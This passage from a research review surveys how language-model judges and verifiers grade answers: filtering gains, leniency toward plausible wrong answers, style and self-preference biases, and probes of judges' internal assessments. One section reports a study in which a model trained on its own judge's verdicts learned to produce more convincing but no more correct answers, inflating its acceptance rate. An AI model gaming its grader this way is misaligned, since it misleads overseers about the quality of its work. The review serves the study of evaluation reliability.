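Filtering raises the weaker answerer's accuracy by 24 points and the stronger one's by only 2, partly because the stronger answerer has fewer errors to remove. If its errors were as easy to catch as the weaker one's, filtering would raise its accuracy from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 points. The actual gain is 10 points smaller because its errors are harder to catch.

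Iyengar shows that with a fixed question, answerer and verifier, the chance of ending up with a right answer approaches the value of this formula as the number of generated answers grows, but never exceeds it.

Filtering can bring a weaker model close to a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This is one of the better cases. Across all the questions in an area, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between two models.

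Using GPT-4o only to check answers can also save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3 4B with GPT-4o as its verifier reached 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o answering alone (95.2%). GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check an answer and 482 to write one. However, Qwen3 4B scored 93.8% without a verifier, so the verifier added less than two percentage points.

### Where solving ability predicts judging

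When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all questions, better solvers were better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship changed when they separated the questions by difficulty.

On questions of medium difficulty, with d(x) from 0.4 to 0.5, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard questions, with d(x) from 0.1 to 0.3, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65 after some early gains, and in the other two areas it stayed flat as solving ability increased. Most of the stronger models could solve nearly all of the easiest questions but differed as verifiers. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies were about 0.1 apart.

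The difference between the correlations is uncertain because they come from only 15 models. The correlations were below 0.85 on hard and easy questions, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.95 for one of 0.85. The shapes of the curves are better evidence than the correlations.

The next table compares some approximate results in mathematics with what a verifier would score if it solved each problem itself and compared answers. Such a verifier's TPR would equal its solving ability, s, and its TNR would be close to 1, so its balanced accuracy would be about (1 + s) / 2.

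| Difficulty score | Verifier | Solving ability | Balanced accuracy | Expected from solving and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | Qwen3 32B | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | A weaker solver | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Even at medium difficulty, solving 30 percentage points more of the problems raised balanced accuracy by only about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging levels off on hard problems because even the best models solve too few of them. That can't be the whole reason, since Qwen3 32B solved about 60% of the hard problems in the table and would have scored higher by comparing each answer with its own. It probably accepted wrong answers that its own solution would have ruled out.

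As a verifier, GPT-4o was barely more useful than Qwen 2.5 7B for filtering answers to very easy or very hard questions, or answers from strong models. A developer could use Qwen in those cases because it is cheaper, but neither model helped much, with gains of about ten points at most.

### Reasoning models, larger models and other prompts

Most of the verifiers in the study gave fairly short explanations. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict. TPR was again higher on easier questions, and TNR was again lower when the answerer was stronger. Unlike in the earlier tests, TNR was also higher on easier questions, so longer reasoning apparently helped these models find errors in problems they could handle.

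The findings on TPR and TNR also held in mathematics for Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, and for Qwen 2.5 72B with two other prompts. One of these prompts told the verifier to solve the problem before grading. Stronger models' errors were still harder to catch with that prompt, so telling a verifier to solve the problem first is not enough to make it rely on its own solution.

### Newer models on harder mathematics

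*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest check on more recent models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote proofs for university mathematics problems and judged 888 proofs that experts had graded. The table shows six of the models. A separate automatic verifier, trained on expert gradings, scored the models' own proofs.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved (%) | Doctoral-level problems proved (%) | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
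|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 48.9 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved more than twice as many problems as Intern-S2-Preview-35B, but the two judged almost equally well. GLM-5.2 judged nearly as well as GPT-5.5 despite proving far fewer problems.

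Kong and colleagues then compared proving and judging proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems, counting a rejection only if the judge's reasons also agreed with the experts'. Models that proved more of these problems were better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to reject more valid ones (−0.49 with TPR). Proving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, and about −0.16 with balanced accuracy calculated from the same figures. This matches the weak overall link on hard questions in the older models, but solving ability may still help a judge find errors even when its overall score doesn't improve.

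GPT-5.5's mistakes on valid proofs had little to do with missing knowledge. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like customary omissions or choices of notation. It also missed errors that it rarely made itself. Incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps accounted for 2% of its own failed proofs but 22% of the flawed proofs it accepted.

Solving ability mattered somewhat more in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5 35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower than the frontier ones almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. But Naik and colleagues closed much of the gap without adding knowledge. They ran each small model 12 times with a mixture of general and specialised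 prompts, such as one for checking whether theorems applied, and accepted a proof if at least eight runs approved it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to nine points and brought Qwen3.5 35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models evidently had much of the mathematics they needed but didn't apply it under an ordinary prompt.

The mismatch appears in engineering as well as in proofs. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on the forces in trusses and found that the best solvers weren't always the most reliable at judging students' work.

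### How the three views fit together

The view that a model can grade only what it can answer fits questions of medium difficulty best. This may explain why solving and judging scores matched so closely on JudgeBench, whose questions were neither very easy nor very hard for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving and judging, but they pooled questions of all difficulties within each task, including many where solving ability makes little difference to the verdict.

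A judge needs less knowledge to recognise a bad answer when the answer contains a surface error. It can reject a self-contradictory solution without knowing the right result, so a modest model can be a useful check on a weak answerer. Some of this advantage remains on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged accurately was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. Beating that share can take little skill, though, because a judge that accepted every step would match it, and one that rejected every step would beat it whenever most steps were wrong.

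The view that judging is a separate skill fits easy questions best, because strong models all know the answers but differ in how reliably they notice someone else's mistake. It also helps explain why better prompts improved the small models' judgments of olympiad proofs.

The kind of question matters as well as its difficulty. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that filtering helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

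### When judge and answerer improve together

A developer who upgrades the judge usually also has to grade a newer model's answers. The new judge may solve more questions, but the new answerer's remaining errors will be harder to find. In the filtering example, the judge's TNR on the stronger model's answers would have to rise from 0.17 to 0.58 just to bring the filtered answers from 82% to 90% correct.

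Lu and colleagues found that better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did. More accurate models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. This difference may explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older models, found that larger models often gained relatively more from checking themselves.

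Harder errors also distort the scores judges report. With the rates from the filtering example, the judge would mark 61% of the weaker model's answers as correct when 50% are, and 93% of the stronger model's when 80% are. The stronger model's error rate would appear as 7% instead of 20%, and a developer might conclude that the model had almost mastered the test.

A judge's accuracy on an older model's answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new model's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a verifier on errors made by the model it will check, to measure how often it accepts wrong answers, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make.

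## Why judges that could solve a problem still accept convincing wrong answers

Judges often accept wrong answers to questions they can solve, as Llama 3.1 405B did in Lin and colleagues' tests. One explanation is that a judge rates how plausible an answer looks without working out the right one.

Suppose 15 people buy $12 tickets with a 20% group discount. They pay 15 × 12 × 0.8 = $144. Someone who subtracts $20 instead of 20% from the full price of $180 gets $160, and both the total and the steps look plausible. A judge that only checks whether the answer looks right may accept it, even if it would have got $144 by solving the problem itself.

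### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) measured how far plausibility and correctness can diverge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained on those verdicts. A hidden answer key, not used in training, showed how many answers were correct.

Training the model on the judge's verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 mathematics test questions, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by three points and the judge became no more lenient, so the inflated acceptance rate came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method.

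The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors. They also convinced judges that weren't used in the training. The table shows how judges handled the model's answers before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | After (%) | Balanced accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
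| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 44 | 55 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The strict panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama accepted alone. That was the best of three training runs, which averaged 65%. Qwen3-4B already accepted nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers before training.

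With Gemma 3 12B as both answerer and judge, the acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise at all in the other two.

### Why the gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy

If a is the share of answers that are correct, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is:

gap = (1 − a) × (1 − TNR) − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because the pass rate can't exceed 1. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything, which makes the first term 1 − a and the second zero. With an accuracy of about 0.20, the limit is about 0.80, and the trained model's gap reached 0.74.

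Therefore, the fewer mistakes a model makes, the smaller the gap can be, as the next table shows. Zhou calculated these limits from accuracy before training.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93 |
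| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | – |

The main result depends on limiting the model's reasoning. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off extended reasoning and requiring answers in a short, fixed format. When models are allowed to reason on problems this easy, the gap should be closer to 0.1 than to 0.7.

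The gap can be small even when the judge misses many mistakes. With reasoning allowed, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong. The weakness can also appear without suppressing reasoning if the task is hard enough. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs that passed hidden tests only 30% of the time, and as a judge it accepted 45% of the failing ones. Qwen3-8B did better but still accepted 26%.

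### Committing to an answer before judging

Judges accept fewer wrong answers when they must write down their own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Zhou tested this on wrong answers that the trained model had given to 128 questions. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before scoring. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate answer throughout. Llama 3.1 8B also improved, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers after committing to its own.

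If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems without seeing the candidate's answer, so its false acceptance rate should have been below about 7%. The actual rate of 71.9% shows that the judge was not solving independently, regardless of its prompt. This may be why stronger models' errors were still harder to catch in *Variation in Verification*, even with a solve-first prompt.

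Zhou concludes that the candidate's answer anchors the judge, pulling its assessment towards that answer. Making the judge commit to its own answer first clearly works here, but it also changes how much working the judge does and how candidates are accepted. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its reply format listed the score before the explanation, so it may have given the score before doing any working. Committing first forces the judge to produce its own answer. The method also accepts a candidate only if the two answers match, so the judge can't solve the problem correctly and then approve a different result. Independence, extra working and the strict matching rule may each contribute to the improvement.

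Withholding the candidate answer while the judge solved the problem worked about as well. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Using these blind solutions as the training signal also prevented score inflation, and the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy stayed flat, so the more reliable judge didn't make it better at solving problems.

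Committing to its own solution first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. To test this on programming, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each task and measured the gap between how often they approved their choice and how often it passed the tests. Committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

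A mistaken belief can also make a judge reject good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for errors in answers based on a source text. With the source, the judge flagged 15% of correct answers. Without it, the judge flagged 20% of them when given only the answer, but 54% when also given the question. The question apparently prompted the judge to form its own answer and then check the given answer against it.

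The method also needs a final answer that a program or judge can match. Zhou leaves open-ended work, such as essays and advice, to future research.

### Leniency towards feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a task with many acceptable answers. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, then judged one another's feedback. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and rejected about 7.5% of it for suggesting something incorrect or referring to code that wasn't in the program.

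Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. High raw agreement with the experts doesn't show that a judge can spot invalid feedback, because a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for a typical judge in the study.

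A majority vote of the 14 judges didn't help, since it rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues estimated each model's quality more accurately by using a small set of expert-graded feedback to measure and correct for each judge's error rates. This corrects a model's overall score but not the verdict on any particular piece of feedback.

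The six models whose feedback the experts checked gave valid feedback 86–95% of the time, so they could usually do the task they were judging. But the invalid feedback may have clustered on the hardest programs, where the judges would have failed too. The results therefore show that the judges were lenient, but don't establish that they knew enough to do better on each item.

Other judges also err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury*, 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, cites a verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on competition mathematics. It also cites a reward model with the opposite tendency, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

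Leniency can depend on the prompt as much as on the model. When Zhou gave Llama 3.1 8B a strict prompt for judging programs, its approval rate for the programs it chose was 11 points below their true pass rate. A lenient prompt, which didn't change what the model knew, raised its approval rate for the same programs to 72 points above their true pass rate.

### The influence of style

If judges respond to plausibility, they should favour models that write convincingly. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, using three sets of mathematics problems. Each judge saw two worked solutions and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both were correct, but had the most trouble when both were wrong.

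The researchers then looked at pairs with one right and one wrong solution. Some judges chose correctly almost every time when the model that was better overall had written the right solution, but often less than 20% of the time when the weaker model had written it. Stephan and colleagues infer that judges favour stronger models even when those models are wrong, perhaps because stronger models write more convincing explanations.

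However, problems that a weaker model solves and a stronger one gets wrong are unusual. They may mislead the judge as well as the stronger model, so a preference for the stronger model's style may not explain the whole drop.

To test the role of style more directly, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from surface features. One set of features was sequences of word types, such as a noun followed by a verb, and another was word choice. The classifiers predicted about 70–75% of the verdicts without being able to follow the mathematics. The verdicts are therefore correlated with surface patterns, but this doesn't show that the patterns caused them. Right and wrong solutions may themselves differ in wording. If they do, even the verdicts of a judge that checked every step would be partly predictable from surface features.

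This preference does less harm when the aim is to rank models. The large judges consistently picked the better model of a pair, because favouring the stronger model gives the right ranking. But using a judge to choose between two models' answers raised accuracy by less than one point on average. Having the judge answer the question too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked better.

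In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the style and content of answers separately. They took one model's answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 varied questions, and had GPT-4o mini compare altered versions with answers from GPT-4. The table shows how much each change lowered the model's score.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
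| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Much shorter | 63 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

The judge lowered scores far less for a wrong fact than for an unpleasant tone. Its instructions listed correctness among the criteria but didn't specify how heavily to weigh it. People might also prefer a polite answer with one mistake to a hostile one with none, so the judge may not have missed the errors. Even so, the result shows that a score of this kind is weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

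Across four judges, the overall scores given to models correlated at 0.999 with the same judges' scores for style and 0.88 with their scores for correctness. Because each judge gave all three scores, a good general impression may have raised all the scores. Arena-Hard's standard procedure also has the judge write its own answer before judging, but this is likely to help less than in mathematics because a broad question seldom has a single answer to match.

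A similar preference appears in creative writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people and models compare stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. The model judges preferred the reasoning models' stories in 87–99% of the comparisons that had a winner, while people gave them 58% of their votes. The model judges also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. Their near-unanimity hid wide disagreement among people about the stories.

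Stronger judges are less easily swayed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. But one of the MiniMax models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The study covers only eight judges and one dataset.

### When judges see the answerer's reasoning

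Seeing how a model reached its answer could help a judge find mistakes, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares how judges grade the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The next table covers 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. The paper gives its results as shares of all answers, converted here into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right ones.

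| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) | Right answers accepted, answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) | Balanced accuracy, answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 74 | 94 | 94 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
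| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers, which may have made it more lenient. In one case, the question was who appears in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". Weak judges accepted reasoning that first put the song on the wrong album and then led smoothly to the wrong name.

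Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence, because Claude and DeepSeek's raw agreement with the answer key rose. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its raw agreement just by becoming stricter. Claude caught more errors but also rejected almost half of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Only DeepSeek became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

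The mix of correct and wrong answers had the opposite effect on GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, its raw agreement rose from 75% to 95%, but it accepted 99% of all the answers.

The researchers also altered the reasoning to see what affected the judges' decisions. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject an answer, and inserting false ones made them more likely still. So judges respond to factual errors in the reasoning, but they also penalise true statements that have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

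### Whether the judgment is present but unexpressed

A judge that accepts a wrong answer might still have detected internally that something was wrong. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, 2026) looked for signs of this in the numbers a model computes just before giving its verdict. They asked models whether answers were correct, then used examples with known verdicts to find a pattern in these numbers that separated right answers from wrong ones.

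The pattern also contained information about how the model had to reply. To remove it, the researchers compared the model's internal states when it judged the same material under different instructions, found the directions in which the states consistently differed, and took those directions out of the pattern. The remaining pattern is their estimate of the model's internal judgment.

The table compares this estimate with the model's stated verdict, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. The verdict's score comes from how strongly the model favours one reply over the other.

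| Instruction | Stated verdict | Internal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.818 |
| Is the answer incorrect? Yes or No | 0.665 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.787 |

Confusing instructions made the stated verdict much less reliable but barely changed the internal judgment. When a model gave contradictory verdicts to "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?", its internal judgment still agreed with its verdict on the first question. So a judge can assess an answer correctly and still say the wrong "Yes" or "No".

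With the ordinary question, however, which is the kind most judges get, the internal judgment was only 0.03 better than the verdict, so there was little hidden judgment to recover. The signal also rose from 0.741 to 0.812 after the model was asked to judge, which suggests that the model forms part of its assessment only when it has to make one.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs from LLMBar in which the better-looking answer was deliberately the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, although they typically reached 89% on easier ones. A small classifier that read the same judges' internal activity scored 84.6%, so that activity contained information about which answer was better that the judges' verdicts didn't reflect.

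Some of the classifier's accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, where chance was about 50%. The judges therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. Removing the length bias inside the model did not improve its agreement with people, so this was not enough to make its verdicts reflect that information.

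On JudgeBench, the classifier scored 54.8%, barely above the 54.5% that the judges' own verdicts scored after averaging over both orders. The classifier also gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that finding a signal with a classifier doesn't show that the judge used it to reach its verdict.

These findings suggest two ways a judge can fail to use its knowledge. It may assess an answer well but report the assessment badly, because of confusing instructions or a bias towards style. Or it may be able to solve the problem but not have done so, and therefore have no finished judgment to report. Zhou's mathematics judge looks more like the second case, since it rejected the wrong answers once it had written out its own.

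A judge's internal activity may still help flag doubtful verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activity before the verdict predicted whether four judges would change their choice when the answers swapped places. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) used internal activity to predict whether a model's verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this worked better than the model's own confidence, even when the programs were in a different language from the examples used to train the predictor. The advantage didn't hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b or across sets of programming tasks, so a developer would have to check the method for each new use.

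### What longer reasoning changes

If judges accept wrong answers because they don't work through the problem, more reasoning should help most where an answer can be worked out. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which keeps their stored knowledge the same. On three benchmarks, including JudgeBench, the gains from reasoning were mostly in mathematics and coding. Judgments about knowledge and safety improved little and sometimes got worse. In some of the failures, reasoning led the judge to considerations irrelevant to the question.

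Reasoning also helps less as judges get stronger. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Reasoning raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 2.8 points and the strongest judge's by 0.4. Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting raised its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges on tasks with images, reasoning helped smaller models more than those with about 30 billion parameters. One of the larger models became slightly worse at judging open-ended answers when it used reasoning.

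A judge that reasons at length can still be misled by the answerer's reasoning. In a study by Tu and colleagues, the reasoning model GLM4-Z1-32B accepted 19% of the wrong answers to Natural Questions when it saw only the answers, while the ordinary GLM4-32B accepted 61%. GLM4-Z1-32B accepted 57% when it also saw the answerer's reasoning.

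## How a judge's own mistakes, and mistakes shared between models, shape its verdicts

A model that can solve 95% of a set of questions still has to grade answers to the 5% it can't solve. If it also sticks to its wrong answers more firmly than a weaker model would, knowing more makes its mistakes rarer but harder to correct. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect by studying self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others.

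### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Stronger models tend to choose their own answers more often, but that could be because their answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks with known answers: competition mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

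The models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When only one of the two answers was right, better solvers picked the right one more often, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. In mathematics, when Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right 97% of the time.

The harmful cases are those in which the judge is wrong and the other model is right. Chen and colleagues measure them like this:

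harmful self-preference = (pairs in which the judge prefers its own wrong answer) / (pairs in which its answer is wrong and the other is right)

If a judge answers wrongly in 20 such pairs and still prefers its own answer in 15, the value is 75%. The published figures average this value over the seven competitors. In mathematics, it rose from 57.5% for Qwen 2.5 3B to 86.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B. On factual questions, it rose from 30.1% for Llama 3.2 3B to 73.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

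The trend is less regular than these figures suggest. The four Llama models stayed between 29% and 40% in mathematics, and in programming the 3B and the newest 70B versions both scored 44%. The 86.2% also rests on very few cases, because Qwen 2.5 72B rarely failed a problem that a weak competitor solved. Against five of the seven competitors, the figure is exactly 100%. The problems that Qwen failed and a weak competitor solved are also atypical, and some may have a faulty answer key.

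The judges in these tests gave a one-letter verdict with no reasoning. Chen and colleagues then let five of them reason for up to a few hundred tokens before giving a verdict, and tested related models trained to reason at length. The table averages harmful self-preference over the five judges.

| Task | Verdict only (%) | Short reasoning (%) | Long-reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 29 | 22 |
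| Programming | 52 | 32 | 11 |
| Factual questions | 66 | 54 | 49 |

The long-reasoning versions are different models, so the first two columns give the cleaner comparison. As in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, reasoning helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and programming.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

If a judge can't tell which of two answers is right and guesses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. Its harmful self-preference will then be 50%, even though it would have picked anyone else's wrong answer just as often. Such uncertainty is likely to be common, because the measure counts only questions that the judge itself got wrong.

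Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for it with a swap. They recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer over a right one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the right answer as it was, and asked again:

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

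For the coin-tossing judge, the excess is 50% − 50% = 0. Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in those studies exceeded the control, and 44% of the experiments showed no excess or a negative one. The judges' votes were split about as evenly when the wrong answer came from another model as when it was their own, which suggests that the uncertainty came from hard questions.

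The average hides a difference between small and large judges. The next table gives results on the factual questions.

| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
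| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |

About a third of the effect remains for the strongest judges, so the concern about capable judges is better supported than the overall figure of 10.4% suggests.

The swap doesn't separate a judge's attachment to its own text from its belief in a wrong answer. A judge that believes a mistake will vote for either version if the other model made the same mistake, so the excess will be zero. If the mistakes differ, the judge may prefer its own answer because it believes that answer, and would do so whoever had written it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, programming and factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen 2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen 2.5 72B by 8. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own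 version. The remaining preference in the three large judges probably comes from the way the answer is written or argued.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own writing, a developer can have another model grade its answers. But banning a judge from grading its own work won't help much when it is mistaken about the question, because it will accept the same mistake from any model.

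Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps, and they describe the results as inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess fell for all five judges on factual questions and for four of the five in programming, but it rose for three of the five in mathematics. One of those three was Qwen 2.5 14B, whose excess went from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it. The −2.8 is based on only 28 wrong answers, so the mathematics comparison is rough.

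### Eight judges ranking the same medical answers

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing who wrote them. The bias for each answer is

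answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

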